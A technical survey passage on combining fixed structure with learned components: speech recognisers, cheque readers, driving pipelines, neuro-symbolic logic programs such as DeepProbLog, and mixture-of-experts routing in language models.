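The relative improvement ranged from 7% on broadcast news to about a third on Switchboard. A more elaborate mixture system needed 2,000 hours of speech to reach an 18.6% error rate on Switchboard.

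In the Switchboard tests, the gain came from both neighbouring frames and extra layers. A network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring frames had an error rate of 29.4%, higher than the mixtures' rate. Adding neighbouring frames reduced it to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers, with about the same total number of weights, reduced it to 19.6%.

The deep networks still depended on an older mixture system, which produced the frame labels they trained on. On the Bing task, the final network was more accurate when the labelling system was more accurate. Errors in one stage can therefore damage another through its training data as well as its input.

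### Training a cheque reader through its search

These networks learned mainly to label frames, although users of a speech recogniser care about words. LeCun and colleagues had a similar problem in the AT&T cheque reader. Training a character recogniser on clean, separate characters does not prepare it for the badly cut ones that the segmenter will send it. Their 1998 solution, the *graph transformer network*, let them train the recogniser on the errors of the whole system.

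In such a network, the stages exchange graphs. In the cheque reader's graph, the nodes are possible cuts between characters. Each arc stands for one possible character between two cuts and carries the recogniser's penalty for it. A path from start to end is one reading of the cheque, and the Viterbi algorithm performs the final search for the cheapest path that the grammar allows. It computes

v(n) = min [ c(i) + v(s(i)) ],

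where v(n) is the lowest total penalty of any path to node n. The minimum covers all arcs i that lead into n, c(i) is the penalty of arc i, and s(i) is the node it comes from.

Yes-or-no steps can block backpropagation, but choosing a path does not, because the formula contains only additions and minimums. The penalty of the winning path is the sum of the penalties of its arcs, so its derivative with respect to an arc's penalty is 1 if the arc is on the path and 0 otherwise. A minimum has no derivative where two paths tie exactly, but LeCun and colleagues point out that this does not disturb training. Ordinary backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute the gradients for the recogniser's weights.

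They considered several loss functions. One of them is

L = (lowest penalty of a correct path) − (lowest penalty of any path).

The loss is zero when the best path is correct and positive otherwise. Suppose a cheque contains "34", and the segmenter has considered cutting the 4 into two strokes. The correct path has a penalty of 0.2 for the 3 and 0.9 for the 4, a total of 1.1. A wrong path, "311", has the same 0.2 for the 3, then 0.3 and 0.4 for the two strokes, a total of 0.9. The wrong path has the lower total, so the loss is the difference, 0.2. Training lowers the penalty for reading the whole 4 as a 4 and raises the penalties for reading its halves as 1s. The 3 lies on both paths, so its two derivatives cancel.

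Without the second term of the loss, training would only lower the penalty of the correct path, and the recogniser could achieve a low loss by giving every symbol a low penalty and ignoring the image. Even with that term, training stops as soon as the correct path has the lowest penalty, however small the margin. LeCun and colleagues therefore preferred a version that replaces each minimum with −log Σ exp(−penalty), summed over the same paths, so that every path has some influence.

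The clearest evidence for joint training comes from a related system that read words written on a pen computer. After initial training on single characters, training on whole words reduced the share of misread words from 22.5% to 17%. When answers were restricted to a dictionary of 25,461 words, whole-word training reduced the share from 4.6% to 3.2%. The test set had only 881 words, but a second design without a segmenter improved by a similar proportion, from 38% to 26%.

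The cheque reader is better known but provides weaker evidence. It read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly and misread 1%, while its predecessor read 68% correctly and also misread 1%. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar and easier tuning. They say joint training mattered little here because it adjusted only a small subset of the parameters.

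Joint training also cannot recover a reading that an early stage has left out of the graph, so the segmenter proposes more cuts than necessary and later stages select among them.

### End-to-end speech recognition

*Connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, trains a speech recogniser through a similar sum over paths. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. A fixed rule turns a sequence of these symbols into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, the sequence s – – e e – e e – – becomes "see", and the blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. The probability of a text C is

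P(C|X) = Σ Π P(aₜ|hₜ),

where hₜ is the network's encoding of the audio at frame t and aₜ is the symbol at that frame. The product covers all frames, and the sum covers every sequence of symbols that reduces to C.

Training increases this probability directly, so it needs no frame labels, and a system that outputs letters needs no pronunciation dictionary. *HMM vs. CTC for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) writes the older hybrid as almost the same sum. The hybrid divides each network output by the label's frequency and multiplies it by a transition probability, while CTC drops these two factors and adds the blank. The hybrid can also learn from all possible alignments at once, without initial frame labels, if the probabilities are scaled carefully.

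Other end-to-end designs remove more of the prescribed structure. CTC treats the symbols at different frames as independent given the audio. A *transducer* adds a network that also uses the previous letters. An *attention-based encoder-decoder* learns which parts of the audio matter for each output, so it must learn even the left-to-right order from data.

By 2023 the best end-to-end systems had overtaken the best hybrids on standard tests. On Switchboard, with 300 hours of training speech, Prabhavalkar and colleagues give a word error rate of 5.4% for the best end-to-end system and 6.6% for the best hybrid. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, the figures are 1.8% and 2.3% for the clearer recordings and 3.7% and 4.9% for the harder ones. The architecture is probably not the only reason, since the last large gains on LibriSpeech came from methods that also learn from tens of thousands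 of hours of untranscribed speech.

The end-to-end systems had disadvantages too. They usually needed many more passes through the training data, and they did worse when little transcribed speech was available. Rare words remained a problem. Engineers can adapt a classical recogniser to new subject matter by replacing its language model, but an end-to-end network has no separate language model to replace.

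Google put some of the removed parts back into the speech recognisers on its phones. In 2019 the Pixel 4 ran a transducer, followed by a second model that rescored its best answers. A hand-designed component steered the recogniser towards words that were likely in the context, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues call this component critical for accuracy. The 2021 version, which added a separate language model for rare names, was significantly better than Google's 80-gigabyte cloud recogniser.

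Richard Sutton counts speech among the fields where general methods displaced built-in knowledge, and Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, call end-to-end systems "now-dominant". Some of the fixed parts have survived, however. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared 86 recognisers as of March 2026. They list the types of decoder, the part that produces the text, for the open models:

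| Decoder | Number of models | Alignment of sound and text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 32 | Learned |
| CTC | 26 | Fixed rule |
| Large language model | 12 | Learned |
| Transducer | 8 | Fixed rule |

The list contains no hidden Markov models, but 34 of its 78 entries (a few models count twice) still move through the audio from left to right by a fixed rule. These entries are less accurate but much faster. The most accurate system, Cohere Labs Transcribe, has a transformer decoder and averaged 5.42% word errors while processing audio at 525 times the speed of speech. The best transducer averaged 6.05% at 3,390 times the speed of speech.

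*Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* (2025) also links the old hybrids to current recognisers, many of which are still finite-state machines that advance frame by frame. Newer systems still use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sentences, though Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that they keep far fewer than the old hybrids did.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

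A driving system is harder to train on examples and to test than a speech recogniser, because the car's steering changes what its cameras record next, while a recogniser's output has no effect on the recording.

The classical design for self-driving cars is also a pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a mapping and localisation stage that works out where the car is, and a perception stage that finds objects, drivable areas and the speeds of other road users. Further stages predict what the others will do, plan a path and control the car. The stages pass along explicit lists of objects, usually represented as boxes, and of expected paths.

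In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that turned a coarse camera image and laser readings directly into a steering direction. It had a single hidden layer of 29 units, learned from simulated pictures of roads, and could follow a path at walking speed.

Stanford University's car Stanley won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, using a designed, modular pipeline with some learned stages. Its lasers identified flat ground nearby, and the software used camera images of that ground as training examples for recognising drivable terrain further away. The training signal came from another stage of the pipeline rather than from how well the car drove.

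In 2016 engineers at Nvidia returned to the single-network approach and trained a convolutional network to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. The engineers therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right of centre, and paired them with the steering that would return the car to the middle.

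### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test compares a system's planned path with the path a human took in a recording. Such a test is easy to run, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that it often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the system's own mistakes. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next.

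Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In 2023, a small network given only the car's recent motion rivalled camera-based planners on a widely used open-loop test. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark from 2024, the same design completed none of the routes successfully. UniAD, a much more elaborate system, completed about 16%. A simpler network called TCP completed 30%, although its planned paths were on average more than twice as far from the expert's as UniAD's were. TCP had extra help in training from an expert with access to the simulator's internal data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which architecture is better, but it does show that open-loop scores are a poor guide to driving ability.

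Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings and render what the car would see wherever it goes. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of them to compare several kinds of driving system. Even in these simulators, some tests are only partly closed-loop, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements instead of reacting to the car.

### Checking modules and compounding errors

The main argument for modules is that engineers can check them. If a car brakes for no reason, its developers can search the perception module's list of objects for something that wasn't there. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* adds that a team can improve or replace one module without changing the others.

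The usual reply is that errors compound. If each of four stages handles 99% of situations correctly, their errors are independent, and no stage corrects another, the whole pipeline handles only about 96% correctly. Later stages can sometimes correct earlier ones, as the Viterbi search does, but only if the interface keeps enough information. A perception stage that assigns a 30% probability to a pedestrian might leave the pedestrian off its list, and the planner then receives nothing that would make it slow down. Training each module separately also gives it the wrong objective. It can penalise an error in the position of a parked car 80 metres away as much as the same error for a cyclist just ahead, which matters more to the driving.

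Joint training addresses both problems without requiring designers to give up modules. UniAD has separate parts for tracking objects, mapping, predicting movements and planning. Its developers train these parts together, and the parts exchange learned vectors instead of finished lists. *Lao Siji* therefore lists UniAD as a "modular" end-to-end system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and argues that such systems keep their structure but organise their training around the final driving behaviour.

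Other end-to-end systems have no intermediate stages. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a network that maps an image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" directly to an action. It contrasts this network with others that also learn side tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating distances. The side tasks make a network easier to interpret, but they are weaker evidence of why the network chose an action than a classical module's output would be, because the planner may not have used the detector's output.

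Commercial systems have also moved towards joint training. In early 2024, Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixed design. Learned vectors connect its components, so training can pass errors back through the whole system, but the system also produces explicit representations of objects and road features. A separate layer in the car checks the planned path before the car follows it. Comparing the two companies' safety records wouldn't show which design is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and the amount of human supervision.

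## Logic programs with learned predicates

The fixed part of a hybrid can also be a set of logical rules. A network recognises what is in the input, such as a digit or a red light, and the rules determine what follows from it. A rule such as the definition of addition also covers cases that never appeared in training, whereas the search in a speech recogniser only chooses between possible readings of the input.

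In logic programming, a rule has the form "conclusion :- condition, condition", where the comma means "and". Conditions and conclusions consist of *predicates*, which name a property or a relation. For example, the statement digit(X, 3) means that image X shows a 3. The predicate is a learned component if a network estimates how likely such a statement is.

### Rules as the starting weights of a network

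KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) came from the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s. An expert supplies roughly correct rules, a program converts them into a network, and backpropagation then adjusts the network using examples.

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the conversion with the rule "A if B and C and D and not E". The algorithm creates a unit for A and gives the connections from B, C and D a weight of 4 and the connection from E a weight of −4. It then subtracts a threshold of (P − ½) × 4 from the unit's input, where P is the number of conditions without a "not", so the threshold here is 10. If B, C and D are true and E is false, the unit receives 12 − 10 = 2, and its output is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If any condition fails, the input is −2 or less and the output is at most 0.12. Before training, the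 network therefore gives the same answers as the rules. The algorithm also adds connections with weights near zero so that training can use inputs the rules ignore.

One test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where the enzyme that copies the gene attaches. Each example was a sequence of 57 DNA letters. The rules came from the biological literature and required, among other things, certain letters about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene. As written, they accepted none of the 53 real promoters in the data.

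They were still a good starting point for learning. The online record of the data, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1987), now lists the errors that several methods made when each of the 106 sequences in turn served as the test case. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network 8, a biologist's hand-made method 12 and a decision-tree program 19.

A difference of four errors is small, but the rules had a clearer effect when data were scarce. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. The advantage shrank with more examples. On a second task, finding the points where a cell cuts out superfluous genetic material, KBANN did about two percentage points worse than the ordinary network on the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that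 the rules for this task were too sparse, or that they kept the network from finding a very different solution.

They also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding superfluous conditions did little harm, even at one for every two original conditions, but reversing 30% of the conditions made KBANN worse than a network without rules. A network with KBANN's connections but random weights did no better than an ordinary one, so the layout alone gave no advantage.

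KBANN's rules could not contain variables, so they could refer to the letter at position −12 but not to "any two numbers X and Y". Training could also change every weight, so the finished network might no longer follow the rules. Anyone who wanted readable rules after training had to extract them from the weights. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes an extraction method whose rules closely matched the network's accuracy.

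### Kautz's six types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems into six types by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together. The table follows *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026), with some examples added.

| Type | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro-Symbolic | An ordinary network whose inputs and outputs are symbols | A language model |
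| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem-solver calls a network as a subroutine | The Go program AlphaGo |
| 3. Neuro\|Symbolic | A network and a reasoning program work side by side, usually with the network supplying the symbols | A program that answers questions about pictures |
| 4. Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Symbolic rules shape a network's training | A network that learns from problems solved by an algebra program |
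| 5. Neuro_Symbolic | Rules become part of a network's weights or loss function | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A full reasoning engine operates inside a network | None, in Kautz's view |

KBANN fits the fifth type best. DeepProbLog, the system in the next example, is closer to the third because its rules remain a separate program. The boundaries between types are loose. Scaraggi and colleagues note that there are several rival classifications and that none is generally accepted.

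### Adding two handwritten digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended an existing language for logic with probabilities, ProbLog, so that a network can supply some of the probabilities. Their standard example is a program that receives two images of handwritten digits and computes the sum. It has one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.

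The predicate "digit" is learned. For each image, a convolutional network outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1. The logic program takes these probabilities as input and applies a fixed definition of addition.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5. It gives the second image 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 2. To find the probability that the sum is 7, DeepProbLog takes four steps:

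1. It collects every instance of the rule that could produce a sum of 7 and runs the network on both images.
2. It rewrites these instances as one formula: the first digit is 0 and the second is 7, or the first is 1 and the second is 6, and so on.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
4. It puts the network's probabilities into the circuit, multiplying for "and" and adding for "or".

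Only two pairs that sum to 7 have a probability above zero. The pair 3 and 4 contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the pair 5 and 2 contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the sum is 7 with probability 0.54. The remaining probability is split between 3 + 2 = 5 (0.28) and 5 + 4 = 9 (0.18).

The third step matters more when alternatives can overlap. In another example, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, which have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the two probabilities would double-count the case where both happen. The compiled circuit avoids this and gives 0.28 instead of 0.3.

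### How the sum teaches the digits

Each training example consists of two images and the correct sum, without labels for the digits. If the correct sum is 7, a suitable loss is

L = −ln P(7) = −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62.

Let p₃ be the probability that the first image is a 3, q₄ the probability that the second is a 4, and so on. Then P(7) = p₃q₄ + p₅q₂, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂p₃ = −q₄ / P(7) = −0.6 / 0.54 ≈ −1.11

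∂L/∂p₅ = −q₂ / P(7) = −0.4 / 0.54 ≈ −0.74.

Raising either probability would lower the loss, but raising p₃ would lower it more. Because the network's outputs must sum to 1, training raises p₃ and lowers p₅. Backpropagation carries these derivatives into the network and adjusts its weights as usual.

The same correction follows from Bayes' rule. Given that the sum is 7, the first image is a 3 with probability 0.42/0.54 ≈ 0.78. The gradient step moves the network's estimate for a 3 from 0.7 towards 0.78, as if the label were 0.78. For the second image, it moves the estimate for a 4 from 0.6 towards 0.78, a larger correction because the estimate started lower.

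If the digits were really 5 and 2, this step would go in the wrong direction. Other examples correct the mistake, because images that look like the first one will also appear in pairs that sum to 14, which a 3 cannot produce. Two images of the same digit d always sum to 2d, so if the training set includes such pairs, only the correct reading of the digits satisfies all the sums.

### Gains in data efficiency and generalisation

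*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), an extended study, compared the program with a convolutional network that learned to map two images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test images.

| Training examples | Convolutional network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46 | 97.20 |
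| 3,000 | 78.32 | 92.18 |
| 300 | 23.64 | 67.19 |

The fixed rule helped more when there was less training data, as it had with KBANN. With 300 examples, however, DeepProbLog's results varied by about 25 percentage points from run to run. The comparison also favours DeepProbLog, since the other network had to learn addition as well as how to recognise digits. The 2018 study included a fairer baseline, which processed each image separately with the same convolutional layers. It learned faster than the plain network but was still slower and less accurate than DeepProbLog.

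The rule also let Manhaeve and colleagues reuse the digit network. They put it into a program for adding two-digit numbers, which got 93.36% of the sums right without further training. The convolutional network reached 60.85% after training on 15,000 two-digit examples, and 1.34% after 1,500. In another test, the fixed program was a sorting procedure, and a network learned when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error.

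Later systems have shown similar gains. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks, then chose moves better than purely neural systems when there were more disks. The paper came from an October 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS. They still call it a hypothesis that explicit rules allow smaller models and less training data in general. This caution seems right, because most of the tests are puzzles whose rules the designer knows completely.

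### Logic without derivatives

Yes-or-no rules normally block backpropagation, but DeepProbLog avoids this by applying its addition rule to every possible pair of digits and weighting each result by the pair's probability. The weighted total changes smoothly with the network's outputs, even though addition works on whole numbers.

Marra and colleagues argue that the symbolic part of a neuro-symbolic system does not always have to be differentiable, contrary to what some critics conclude. Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights, but some methods get a usable learning signal without differentiating the reasoning procedure.

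EM-NeSy, a 2026 method, lets any reasoning engine calculate how likely each symbol is given the correct answer, then trains the network towards those probabilities. In the digit example, the engine would return 0.78 for the 3. If the engine calculates exactly, the gradient is the same as DeepProbLog's. *Abductive learning* revises the network's guesses until they fit the rules. If the network reads 3 and 5 but the sum is 7, the reasoner might change the reading to 3 and 4, and the network would train on the new reading. Other methods run a solver several times with slightly different inputs and estimate a gradient from how its solutions change.

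These methods address the objection, but they may need extra runs of the solver, and an approximate reasoner changes the learning signal.

### Rules in the loss function

Designers can add a penalty to the loss when a network's outputs break a rule, instead of running a logic program. Logic Tensor Networks do this with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. *Semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule.

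Suppose the rule is "if the light is red, stop", and a network outputs r = 0.9 for a red light and s = 0.6 for stopping. If these are probabilities of independent events, the rule is broken only when the light is red and the car doesn't stop, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.45. One common fuzzy-logic formula for "if" instead gives the rule a degree of truth of min(1, 1 − r + s) = 0.7, and the penalty is the difference from 1, which is 0.3.

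These penalties fit easily into ordinary training, and the finished network runs without any reasoning step, so nothing enforces the rule after training. Some violations may remain because allowing them gives a better fit to the data, and Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty cannot guarantee future outputs will obey the rule. DeepProbLog still uses the program after training, so people can inspect how each answer followed from the symbols, or change the program without retraining the network.

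A penalty also does not control how the network satisfies the rule. In the example, the network can reduce either loss by raising s or by lowering r. A network that never reports a red light satisfies the rule perfectly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that such trivial solutions are a particular problem when few examples have labels and the rules provide most of the supervision.

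### Right answers from wrong symbols

A system can also give the right answers while its symbols have the wrong meaning. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this a *reasoning shortcut* and defines it as a way of assigning symbols to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true symbols.

Suppose a driving system has a rule to stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network could represent pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision every time, because both lead to stopping. The mistake matters if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

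*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) linked shortcuts to the optima of the loss function. A shortcut can have the lowest possible loss, so longer training doesn't push the network away from it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that high accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either.

In one DeepProbLog experiment, the program received three images of digits, and the only information given was that the first two digits add up to the third. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. In another, two networks were trained on pictures of two coins, labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 11 found the intended solution, 33 found an equivalent one, such as swapping heads and tails, and 56 found neither.

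Manhaeve and colleagues fixed both cases. For the three images, they added a penalty for using too few of the ten digits across a batch. A weak penalty failed, a medium one sometimes worked, and a strong one worked consistently. The penalty prevents a collapse to one symbol, but it would not detect two swapped symbols, because the network would use both equally often. For the coins, ten additional examples with a label for one coin raised the success rate to 92%. In a simplified poker game, however, 4 of 10 runs failed despite extra information in a tenth of the examples, and some of these runs confused queens with aces.

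The risk depends on the rules and on which examples the training set contains. If all the training pairs for addition combined a 1 with a 4 or a 2 with a 3, the network could swap 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

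Designers can label the intermediate symbols directly, as in *concept bottleneck models*, but this gives up much of the benefit of learning from final answers alone. A pre-trained vision-language model can supply the labels instead, but they will include any mistakes it makes about what the symbols mean. Users can also correct individual symbols if they understand them. Additional rules can exclude some wrong readings, though Marra and colleagues note that satisfying the rules still may not identify the intended reading.

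Some researchers also blame the assumption that the network's symbols are independent. If a sum of 7 could equally well be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, a network that splits its probability between the two also gives weight to 3 + 2 and 5 + 4, which are wrong. To reach the lowest loss, it must put all its probability on one pair, even if the images don't justify the choice. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a design choice in particular models, and that others let symbols depend on one another directly. They accept the criticism of models that assume independence.

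### The cost of exact inference

To calculate the probability of an answer, DeepProbLog has to solve a problem called *weighted model counting*. For a formula φ about n yes-or-no facts, the task is to compute

W(φ) = Σ Π wᵢ(xᵢ),

where the sum covers every combination of facts x that makes φ true, and wᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that fact i has the value xᵢ. There are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or more than a billion for 30 facts. The problem is *#P-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases.

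The system does most of the computation at the start, when it compiles the formula into a circuit. It can then reuse the circuit when the network's probabilities change, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. In Manhaeve and colleagues' experiments on one-digit addition, preparing the circuit took about 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating the network and the circuit took 0.002 seconds. For the poker game, preparation took 1.3 seconds and evaluation took 0.05. But in the worst case, the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so the circuit may be impossible to build or store.

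The structure of a problem sometimes makes it unnecessary to enumerate every combination. Two four-digit numbers, with each digit given as an image, consist of eight images and have 10⁸ possible readings. *DeepProofLog* (2025) instead adds column by column and keeps only the probability of a carry, which leaves at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases per column, or 800 for all four. This works because the carry contains everything a column needs from the columns before it, but many problems can't be divided this neatly.

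When there are too many combinations to compute a probability exactly, researchers approximate it. Some methods sample a limited number of combinations. Others tighten upper and lower bounds on the probability until the gap is small enough. A-NeSI trains another network to approximate the reasoning, so a learned component replaces part of the designed structure. Running circuits on graphics processors speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

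Marra and colleagues cite such methods to reject the claim that neuro-symbolic systems cannot scale. Their strongest example is protein design, where training with an approximate loss has handled samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. They helped to develop several of the methods they cite, so they are not neutral. They concede that exact inference can remain intractable and that approximations may weaken accuracy or guarantees. Their examples show that some neuro-symbolic systems can scale, but a designer still has to find a suitable approximation for each problem and test how good it is.

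### Layers that check or repair outputs

Rules can also act after the network produces its output. A constraint layer compares each proposed output or action with a formal specification, and accepts, changes or rejects it. The grammar in the AT&T cheque reader did this for amounts, and proof checkers do it for mathematical proofs. In protein design, such a layer can enforce an exact number of certain amino acids or a total electric charge. A network alone often fails to meet several such requirements at once.

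For a system that acts in the world, researchers call the layer a *shield*. It blocks actions that the specification forbids, both in operation and during training. Blocking during training matters for a robot that learns by trial and error, because a penalty would teach it to avoid collisions only after some had occurred.

A shield guarantees only that the system meets its specification, and only if its assumptions about perception and the environment hold. A shield with the rule "do not move when there is a pedestrian ahead" stops the car when the network classifies something ahead as a pedestrian. But if an emergency vehicle is allowed to pass red lights and its network mistakes a pedestrian for one, the shield will let it drive on. Similarly, the cheque reader's grammar can ensure that an amount is well formed but not that it is the amount on the cheque.

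A wrong or overly strict rule can also make a system worse by excluding good outputs. Checking further ahead takes much more computation, because the layer has to consider what each action might lead to. Marra and colleagues suggest weaker guarantees where a full one can't be achieved, such as a bound on the probability of a violation, or one that applies only under stated operating conditions.

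## Separately trained modules and the routes between them

In a logic program, the designer states which learned component handles which part of a problem. Other designs leave some of this division open. The designer provides several modules, each with its own parameters, and a way to select and connect them for each input. A learned network can make the selection, or a program can derive it from the grammar of a question.

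### How experts and a gate train each other

The mixture of experts from 1991 relies on a learned selector, called the gate. For an input x, it computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The gate produces a score sᵢ for each expert and sets gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

The obvious way to train the system is to minimise the squared error of y. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this tends to involve many experts in every case. Each expert learns to correct the error that the others leave, so a change in one disturbs all the rest. They instead treated the weights as the probabilities of picking a single expert, which must produce the whole correct answer d by itself. Their loss was

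E = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½‖d − fᵢ‖²).

Its derivatives depend on each expert's share of the credit,

hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−½‖d − fᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−½‖d − fⱼ‖²),

which is large if the gate favoured the expert and its answer was close. The derivatives are

∂E/∂fᵢ = −hᵢ(d − fᵢ)

∂E/∂sᵢ = gᵢ − hᵢ.

Training therefore moves each expert towards the correct answer in proportion to its share, and moves the gate's weights towards the shares.

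Suppose the correct answer is 3, expert 1 outputs 2, expert 2 outputs 1, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5. The two exponentials are 0.61 and 0.14, so the shares are 0.82 and 0.18, and the gate shifts towards expert 1. Although expert 2 made the larger error, expert 1 also receives the larger correction (0.82 × 1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 × 2 = 0.36).

This feedback separates the experts, but it can also lead one expert to handle most inputs. If expert 1 starts out slightly better on most inputs, it gains weight and learns faster on them, which makes it better still. The other experts then hardly learn anything.

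In the 1991 test on vowels, all but two or three experts ended up with weights near zero, whether the mixture had four experts or eight. This did no harm, because the task needed only two or three. The mixtures reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. Every system classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, so the experiment is evidence of faster learning but not of greater accuracy.

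### Experts in large language models

Current language models keep the gate (now usually called a router), the experts and the weighted sum, as Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. The main change is that they run only a few experts at a time. In 1991 every expert processed every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied to very large networks a design that runs only the highest-scoring experts.

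In a transformer, the experts replace the small network that processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately. The router chooses again for every token in every layer. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 384 experts per layer, of which the router picks six, plus one that is always active. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Kimi K2 picks eight of 384 experts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picks four of 128. Developers use experts mainly to add parameters with little extra computation per token, whereas Jacobs and colleagues wanted to keep different subtasks from interfering with each other.

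Running only a few experts makes it more likely that some will take over, because an expert learns nothing from a token the router doesn't send it. Developers therefore push the router to spread tokens fairly evenly. Many add a loss term that penalizes uneven use. DeepSeek mainly adjusts a bias on each expert's score to steer tokens towards underused experts, and adds a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first three layers, it replaces the learned choice with a fixed formula that assigns experts by the token's identity.

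Training the router and experts together can still cause instability. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss, which they traced to extreme values in the expert layers that routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to temporarily select experts using an older copy of the model's parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. They say they don't fully understand why this works.

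### What the experts specialise in

Experts can receive similar numbers of tokens without dividing the work in a way people would recognise. The developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, looked for experts that handled particular topics and found no obvious pattern. Several 2026 studies of the same question reached different answers.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. They collected the texts on which each expert had its largest effect and used a language model to describe what the expert did. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues patents and legal documents. Using most of these descriptions, a second language model could predict whether the expert was active in a new text with an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).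 They also had sentences written to trigger 30 experts in the model OLMoE. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. This is a weak criterion because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, but the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences meant for other experts.

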